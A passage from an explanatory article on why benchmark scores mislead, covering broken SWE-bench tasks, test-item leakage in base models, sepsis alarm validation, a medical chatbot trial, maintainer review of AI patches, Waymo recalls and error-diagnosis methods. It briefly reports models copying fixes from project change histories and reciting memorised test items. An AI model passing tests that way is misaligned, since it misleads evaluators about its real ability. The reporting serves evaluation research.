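Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 30 tasks and the engineers in 69, but the model must have passed 56 of the tasks the agents considered broken and 105 of those the engineers did. Unless weak tests were also a secondary fault in many other tasks, the model must have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading.

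A model can sometimes do this legitimately, by inferring a missing requirement from the surrounding code. It can also guess correctly, or it may have memorized the original fix. OpenAI had earlier found some signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro, though they were rarer than on SWE-bench Verified and no model reproduced a complete fix. A model can also find the fix during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

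Passing a broken task can therefore be a sign that a model has seen the answer before. In one task, the instructions showed lines of text that began with one space, but the tests required two, so a model could pass if it remembered the original code but not if it followed the instructions. If models differ in how much they remember or copy, they will also differ in $b$, and the broken tasks can change their ranking. OpenAI's audit does not give each model's pass rate on the broken tasks, so it does not show whether this happened.

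Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should be trusted without a record of its audits. The record would include the unstated requirements in the tests, the results of leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Readers could use the second score to see whether a model's lead depends on flawed items.

### Test items that models can recite

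*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured leakage in four publicly released base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples followed by a test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Base models tend to continue in the same format, so they produce more questions and answers. The researchers then checked whether these matched other items in the same test.

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the recorded answer, none of which was in its input. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the whole reference solution, not just a working one. One model copied the misspelling "examble" from the original. These matches are much stronger evidence of leakage than a high score, except on WinoGrande, where questions come in nearly identical pairs and a model that sees one can often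 write the other. All four models reproduced 13–14% of that test, but the researchers do not count this as evidence of leakage.

Results for the other tests varied greatly. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 35% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base recited 74% of HumanEval but little of most other tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base recited 7%, and neither model recited any complete item from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

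To see how much the scores might depend on leaked items, the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong and recalculated each model's average over the 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last when leaked items are marked wrong, so its lead depends on those items. This does not show that it is the weakest of the four, because marking an item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak, which is too harsh for easy questions. ERNIE's score without leakage could be anywhere between 68.6 and 85.2, a range that includes all the other models' scores.

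ERNIE solved all six of the HumanEval problems it did not recite. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite and 92% of those it did. If the unrecited problems were new to it, leakage added only a few points on these tests. But its success on them is weak evidence of ability, because a model can have trained on a problem without reciting it in this experiment, and a model that recites 96% of a test has probably seen the rest.

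The same study looked for leaked rules in models that work as agents. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent requirements from the hidden tests that were not in anything it had been given. It did this in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. An automatic judge identified these cases, and some of the rules might be guessable. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonizing a melody in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the tests required. Music textbooks give typical ranges, so this example alone is not conclusive, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

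## What happens when tested systems are put to use

Even a test with a sound answer key and no leaked questions can poorly predict how a system performs in use. Real cases may differ from the test cases, the test may measure something other than what users need, or people may use the system in ways the test didn't cover.

### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that continually scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5.

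In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 38,000 hospital stays, in which it had an AUROC of 0.63. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for about 17% of the others. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

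In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says he does not think Epic made a mistake in its analysis. He explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The two teams therefore tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one.

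Differences between hospitals probably mattered too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures were about right for at least one of these tests.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched it on. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own, and this time the outside results were as good or better almost everywhere:

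| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Two changes may explain why the figures now agree. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, which should reduce distribution shift. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the training labels also followed Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the same definition in their test. But because all four health systems had adjusted the model, the study cannot show how it would have performed without adjustment.

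The AUROC does not measure how many alarms will be false, because it does not depend on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involve sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of these cases flags about 25 of them, but also about 163 of the 959 visits without sepsis, so only 13% of the flagged visits involve sepsis. The AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of alarms were correct there than at Oregon or Emory, because MetroHealth had a lower rate of sepsis.

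These figures also leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases.

The four sites also differed a great deal. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory but would catch fewer at Michigan, where the threshold had to be 14 to catch 60%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long stay. If so, a shift in the mix of cases would affect how well the model does. This fits the table, since the model did best where most cases began in the emergency department, but with only four sites, many other differences would fit equally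 well.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A sepsis model runs on hospital records whether or not anyone consults it, but how well a chatbot works depends on what its user types and what the user does with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

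Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

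The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the best action, which participants did 43% of the time overall.

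Because the scenarios and the answer key stayed the same, the experiment shows where performance dropped. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario but in only 69% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants supplied more later. This is a distribution shift, because the models received fragments instead of complete descriptions. The models also made mistakes of their own. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

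The rest of the loss, more than 34 percentage points, came between the conversation and the participant's answer. Participants were working from mixed advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. When the models were tested alone, a response counted as a success if it contained at least one relevant condition, so a mostly wrong list could get full credit. Such a list is much less useful to someone who can't tell which items to believe.

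Ordinary tests would not have predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues matched questions from medical licensing exams to the ten scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' results in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and had almost no correlation with them. Language models playing patients also got better results than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones.

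The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models are also old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score is not evidence that they are.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

OpenAI found that the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified can be too strict. The tests can also be too lenient, because maintainers, the programmers responsible for a project, reject patches (proposed changes to a program) for reasons that no test covers.

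In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The sample covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

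METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from the automatic tests were still 24 points higher on average than their scores from the maintainers, compared with 35 points without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

The adjustment is rough because the 68% is based on 47 patches, so its margin of error is about ±13 points. If the true figure were 55%, a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would have an adjusted rate of 62% instead of 50%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty, but it is too small to remove the whole difference.

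Some of the rejected patches were only verbose or ignored the project's style, but others failed to fix the reported bug or broke other parts of the program. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers' fussiness about final details is therefore not the main reason for the difference in scores.

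Distribution shift cannot explain the difference either, since the maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests were run on. The tests checked whether certain functions behaved correctly, while the maintainers considered whether the patch belonged in their project. The models also had only one attempt, whereas programmers normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems, so the result does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

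### Driverless cars in closed freeway lanes

In the United States, a company that recalls a vehicle must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed one in July 2026 for 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two series of incidents. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips.

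According to the report, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A car might fail to recognise a construction zone because its training data contained too few of them, but more pictures of cones might not help a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else. The report does not give the number of incidents with each cause or mention training data, and the form's separate field for the cause of a defect is blank.

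Another recall shows that a car can recognize a hazard and still respond wrongly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The June update did not solve the freeway problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The last three came just after another software update meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). No one was hurt in these incidents. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The recall reports contain no test scores, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its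 tests had too few closed lanes or the wrong kinds.

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because they rarely encounter them. Andrew Ng writes in *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* that a good average can hide poor results on rare cases or on cases that matter more than others. His example is a search engine, whose users will forgive a mediocre apple pie recipe but not a search for "youtube" that fails to find YouTube.

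The clearest official account of a cause concerns school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 update that changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do. An older feature was supposed to stop the cars from blocking buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The older feature had not caused this before the update, and the report attributes the fault to the interaction between the two, not to missing data.

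Waymo validated a software fix for its cars' errors around school buses and had installed it in every affected car by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was nearly a year and the fleet was growing. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each.

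### Why field data rarely isolate a cause

The studies of chatbots and patches were experiments, so they could identify where the difference between test and use arose. The researchers kept the cases fixed and changed who received the answers or who judged them. This made the studies less realistic, since nobody was ill and no project adopted the patches. In data from real use, many things change at once. Epic's second sepsis model differs from the first in its algorithm, its definition of sepsis and its adjustment to each hospital, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Underspecification makes such differences harder to explain, because two models with the same training data and test score can behave differently in use.

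A system in use can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors have taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case, and the alarm as correct. If the alarm instead leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition and the alarm counts as false.

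Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that the first effect was small. However, the hospitals already used alarms from the old model, so this comparison cannot show what introducing alarms changed. After the switch, the old model kept running silently on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. But only the new model's alarms could influence the doctors, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alarms to care for patients.

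In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked in high-stakes fields such as health. They use the term "data cascades" for problems that begin in the data and grow worse at later stages, often unnoticed until the system is in use. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one.

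Communications of the ACM describes a problem that could easily start such a cascade. Medical images that show tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older scanners, and models learn to associate the marks of an old scanner with the disease. This mistake would raise a model's score on a held-out test from the same collection. It would become visible only when a clinic with an old scanner began to examine healthy people, long after anyone had thought about where the images came from.

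Interviews are good evidence that such chains of events happen, and they can reveal causes that test scores don't show, such as employers rewarding work on models more than work on data. They are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, who were not a random sample, and someone who has worked on ten projects needs only one bad experience to be counted. Interviews also cannot confirm that the data caused a particular failure. A practitioner may mistakenly blame the data for a fault in the software or in the way people used it. Checking would require correcting the data, retraining the model and seeing whether the failure goes away.

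## Finding which gap causes an error

Correcting the data and retraining the model for every suspected gap is impractical, so developers first narrow down the candidates by comparing error rates on different data sets and subgroups.

### An extra held-out set

Suppose a version of the X-ray classifier is trained only on images from the original hospital. It errs on 2% of its training images and on 10% of images from the other four hospitals. The 8-point difference could come from the sampling gap, distribution shift or both.

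Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, separates the two explanations with an extra held-out set, which developers set aside at random from the training data before training starts. Its images come from the original hospital, but the classifier has never seen them. The developers also need an estimate of how often experts err, a development set (a validation set drawn from the target) and a fresh test set from the target:

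| Error measured on | Error rate | Increase | Likely cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts reading images from the original hospital | 1% | | |
| Training set | 2% | 1 point | Poor fit |
| Extra held-out set from the original hospital | 3% | 1 point | Sampling gap |
| Development set from the target | 10% | 7 points | Distribution shift |
| Fresh test set from the target | 12% | 2 points | Adaptive reuse or chance |

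Each cause has its own remedy. A larger model or longer training can improve a poor fit, and more images from the original hospital can shrink the sampling gap. For distribution shift, the developers need images that resemble those from the other hospitals. If they have tuned the classifier too closely to the development set, Ng's lecture *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions* suggests using a larger development set. Here they should start with the shift, because the sampling gap accounts for only 1 point of the 11-point difference between the experts and the final test.

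Small steps can be due to chance. If each held-out set has 1,000 images, the margin of error is about ±2.1 points on the 7-point step and ±2.7 points on the 2-point step. The developers would need about 1,900 images in each target set for a 2-point difference to be statistically significant.

The 7-point difference might also mean that the new images are harder for everyone. The lecture therefore recommends also measuring expert error on the target. If experts err on 8% of images from the other hospitals, the classifier trails them by about as much there as at the original hospital, and more training data may not help much. A faulty answer key at those hospitals would produce the same pattern, because careful experts would disagree with it too, so someone has to check the key.

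A step can even be negative. In the lecture's example of a speech recogniser for cars, the error rate is 10% on held-out recordings from the training source and 6% on recordings from the target. When the target is easier for the model, comparing only the training and target errors can miss a large sampling gap.

Once developers know that distribution shift is the main problem, Ng advises them to go through about 100 development examples by hand. They might find that most of a speech recogniser's mistakes occur in recordings from cars, while most of its training recordings come from quiet rooms. If the training data include some car recordings, and the recogniser does well on those but badly on held-out ones, that suggests more car recordings in training would help.

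Adding data can also make predictions worse. In Ng's example, a model that predicts New York house prices from size alone becomes less accurate when houses from Detroit are added to its training data, because a house of the same size costs much less there. This is concept shift, and the extra held-out set cannot distinguish it from covariate shift.

### Comparing the inputs directly

Measuring error on the target data requires labels. Without them, developers can still run a two-sample test on the inputs, which checks whether two sets differ more than two random samples from the same source would.

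Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, applied this to a standard benchmark of house numbers photographed by Google Street View. Its official training set has 73,257 images and its test set 26,032, and researchers had assumed that both came from the same distribution. Xiao and colleagues drew two separate samples of 10,000 images from the training set and one from the test set. They used a network trained on other photographs to turn each image into a list of numerical features, and computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for each sample. The distance between two samples is then

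$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For SVHN, the distance was 3.3 between the two training samples but 16.7 between a training sample and the test sample. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. When Xiao and colleagues pooled the SVHN images and split them again at random, both distances were 3.3, so the official split caused the mismatch.

The mismatch hardly affected classifiers, whose loss was about the same with the official and new splits. It mattered much more for generative models that assign a probability to each image. These models normally assign slightly higher probabilities to training images than to test images, but on SVHN two of the three assigned much higher probabilities to the test images. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the test set covers the same kinds of images as the training set but has a larger share of easy ones.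 A researcher who relied on the official test would therefore overestimate how well such a model generalizes.

A two-sample comparison can reveal a difference without showing whether that difference causes errors. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that a large shift in one variable may have no effect on a model that gives it little importance. The comparison also doesn't use labels, so it cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

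### Splitting a drop into covariate and concept shift

With some labelled target data, developers can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from each type of shift. To measure concept shift, they have to compare the model's errors at the source and the target on the same inputs. They can't do this for newborns, for example, if the source has none. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

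$$S(x)\ \propto\ \frac{P(x)\,D(x)}{P(x)+D(x)}$$

Write $r_P(x)$ and $r_D(x)$ for the model's average loss on input $x$ at the source and the target. The drop then splits into three terms:

$$R_D(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_D-r_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[r_D]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_D]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

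Suppose a classifier's patients fall into three groups:

| | Share of source | Share of $S$ | Share of target | Error at source | Error at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 60% | 50% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Intensive care | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Newborns | 0% | 0% | 30% | unknown | 37% |

The overall error rate is 15% at the source and 27% at the target. Applying the source error rates to the shared mix gives 17.5%, so a larger share of intensive-care patients adds 2.5 points. Applying the target error rates to the same mix gives 20.5%, so concept shift adds 3 points. Moving from the shared mix to the target mix adds the other 6.5 points, mainly because of the newborns.

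Cai and colleagues match each term to a remedy. If the model fails on hard but familiar cases, developers can give those cases more weight in training. If it fails on unfamiliar cases, they need to collect examples of those cases. If the error comes from concept shift, they need new labels from the target, or an extra input that explains why the answers differ.

Real data rarely divide cleanly into three groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict whether an example comes from the source or the target. If there are equal numbers of both, each source example is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the estimated probability that it came from the source. A newborn, who could only have come from the target, gets a weight of zero. The method needs enough labelled target data to evaluate a model, which can be much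 less than is needed to train one.

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They attributed 0.78 percentage points of the drop to hard but familiar cases, 6.29 to concept shift and 1.35 to unfamiliar cases, with standard errors of 0.7 to 1 point. Only the concept shift was clearly different from zero. They had deliberately withheld people's education from the model. Marylanders tend to be more educated, so people with identical inputs to the model had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

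The method is less reliable at separating the two covariate terms. In another case, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting the existing data, without adding any, raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. The decomposition had seemed to show that new data was needed, because it attributed 5.15 points to unfamiliar cases and 2.03 to hard but familiar ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that how a case divides between these two terms may not be meaningful.

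The decomposition can also explain why a remedy failed. One popular method for handling distribution shift trains a network to represent images so that source and target are hard to tell apart. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues found that this method reduced the two covariate terms from a combined 7.4 points to 1.7, but concept shift rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the total drop hardly changed. The network now gave similar representations to source and target images that had different answers.

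### Dividing a drop among several causes

If patients at a new hospital differ in age, test results and vital signs all at once, a diagnosis of "covariate shift" doesn't identify which differences lowered the model's performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the drop in performance among such causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

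Suppose a change in patients' ages would raise a model's error rate by 2 points by itself, and a change in how vital signs relate to survival would raise it by 3 points by itself, but together they raise it by 9. If we introduce the age change first, it adds 2 points and the other change adds 7. In the opposite order, the age change adds 6 and the other adds 3. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 4 points for age and 5 for vital signs. In general, if $v(A)$ is the rise in error when only the causes in set $A$ have changed, the share of cause $i$ out of $n$ causes is

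$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{A\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|A|}^{-1}\big[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\big]$$

The shares add up to the whole drop, and a cause that has not changed gets a share of zero. A share can be negative because some changes make a model's task easier.

Zhang and colleagues estimate $v(A)$ by reweighting source examples, because there is no hospital where only the ages have changed. Any such reweighting would fail for the newborns, but Cai and colleagues' method can handle them.

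Developers also have to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The same rise in error can have different correct attributions depending on the direction of influence, and Zhang and colleagues note that developers generally cannot determine that direction from observational data.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some older patients to create a known gap, and applied it to four hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and what happened, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%. This also worked better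 than training on the Southern data, alone or merged with the Midwestern data, because they had only 250 Southern patients. The test confirmed only the gap the researchers had created, not the other causes, which accounted for most of the drop.

Feng and colleagues rank variables without a full causal graph. They assume a simple form for each variable's shift and measure how well that shift explains where performance changed. Their example is a model that predicts readmission to hospital and does worse on heart-failure patients. If a few diagnoses account for the drop, the patients themselves may differ, and retraining could help. But if staff only record those diagnoses differently, changing how the hospital keeps records may work better. The method gives confidence intervals, which matter when there are few labelled target cases. Its results depend on the assumed form of the shifts.

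### Searching for subgroups with high error

All these methods use recorded variables or averages over a whole data set. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that both approaches can miss. Models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays often rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These models therefore miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. Hospital records may not mention the drain, so developers can't simply sort the images by it.

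Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some threshold and whose members have enough in common for people to interpret it. The search uses held-out data, because large networks often fit their training data so well that few errors remain there. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino,

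1. converts each image into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar numbers to an image and a text that describes it,
2. groups images with similar numbers, labels and model outputs, so that the images in a group tend to share a mistake,
3. looks for the phrase whose numbers best match each group.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known faults, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each case, a subgroup was rare in the training data, broke a correlation that the model relied on, or often had wrong training labels. Domino found the faulty subgroup in 36% of cases, while no earlier method found it in more than 23%.

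A slice can also look better than it is. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared Domino with their own method on four image collections with known faults. They measured what share of a slice's ten most typical images belonged to the faulty subgroup, and what share of the whole slice did:

| Image collection | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
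|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| Faces | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| Pairs of digits | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

A developer who looked only at the top ten images of a Domino slice would often get the wrong idea of the rest. CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it groups only the images that the model got wrong, and because it works with a classifier that first predicts named features, such as a bird's size, and then bases its answer on them. The named features included those behind the known faults. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE may do worse when the list of features is incomplete, as it probably would be for a fault nobody had thought of.

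Such a classifier can help show what kind of gap caused an error. In the digit collection, the task was to add two digits, and 90% of the pairs of ones were red. For pairs of ones that were not red, the classifier recognised the digits but got the sum wrong, which suggests its training data had too few of those pairs. In another slice, it misread the right-hand 3 as a 2, so the error was in recognising the digit.

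*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from a slice. Fifteen computer science students looked at images from slices and described where an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected more images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for that type of object.

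By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random samples of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were no more likely to be correct than the others. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods look for errors, so a slice might contain 15 missed trains at night even if the detector finds most trains at night. The three students who saw each slice all agreed on a description only a quarter of the time. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and offers a tool that gathers all the examples matching a description so that developers can test it.

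Searching held-out data cannot reveal faults in cases that the data leave out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, then identifies concepts on which the model scores badly and concepts that a benchmark should cover but does not. Other systems generate new questions to probe for weaknesses, but *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns that many of them rely on unvalidated test cases generated by models. An apparent weakness in such a test may be an error in the answer key.

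### Chance findings

The more subgroups developers check, the more will look bad by chance. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient define 9,920 subgroups with up to three conditions, such as "women over 60 with diabetes". Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 10% in every subgroup, and the developers check 1,000 subgroups of 50 patients each. About 25 of them will still have a measured error rate of 20% or more.

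In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) guard against this by searching for subgroups in one part of the data and testing them in another. For each subgroup, they draw 1,000 random sets of cases with the same size and mix of labels, and count how many have results at least as extreme as the subgroup's. They then correct for the number of subgroups tested, using a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries even when subgroups overlap. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses a correction that lets developers keep searching without fixing the number of tests in advance.

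*Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) cites earlier work concluding that significance tests cannot remove every false discovery, because some random subsets will always show large effects. Testing the subgroups on new data still helps a great deal. If the developers checked the 25 unlucky subgroups on another 50 patients each, on average fewer than one would again have an error rate of 20% or more.

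However, splitting the data this way leaves less in each part. Siegl and colleagues divide theirs into four equal parts, for training, search, testing and a final evaluation. A subgroup of 50 patients would have only about 12 in each part, so the test could easily miss a real fault.

Several confirmed slices may share the same fault. In an experiment in *HiBug2* (2025), fixing one slice also improved the model's performance on slices that overlapped with it. The errors in a confirmed slice can come from too few examples, a misleading correlation or wrong labels, as in Eyuboglu and colleagues' test cases. Developers have to look at the training examples to tell which.

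## Tracing errors to particular training examples

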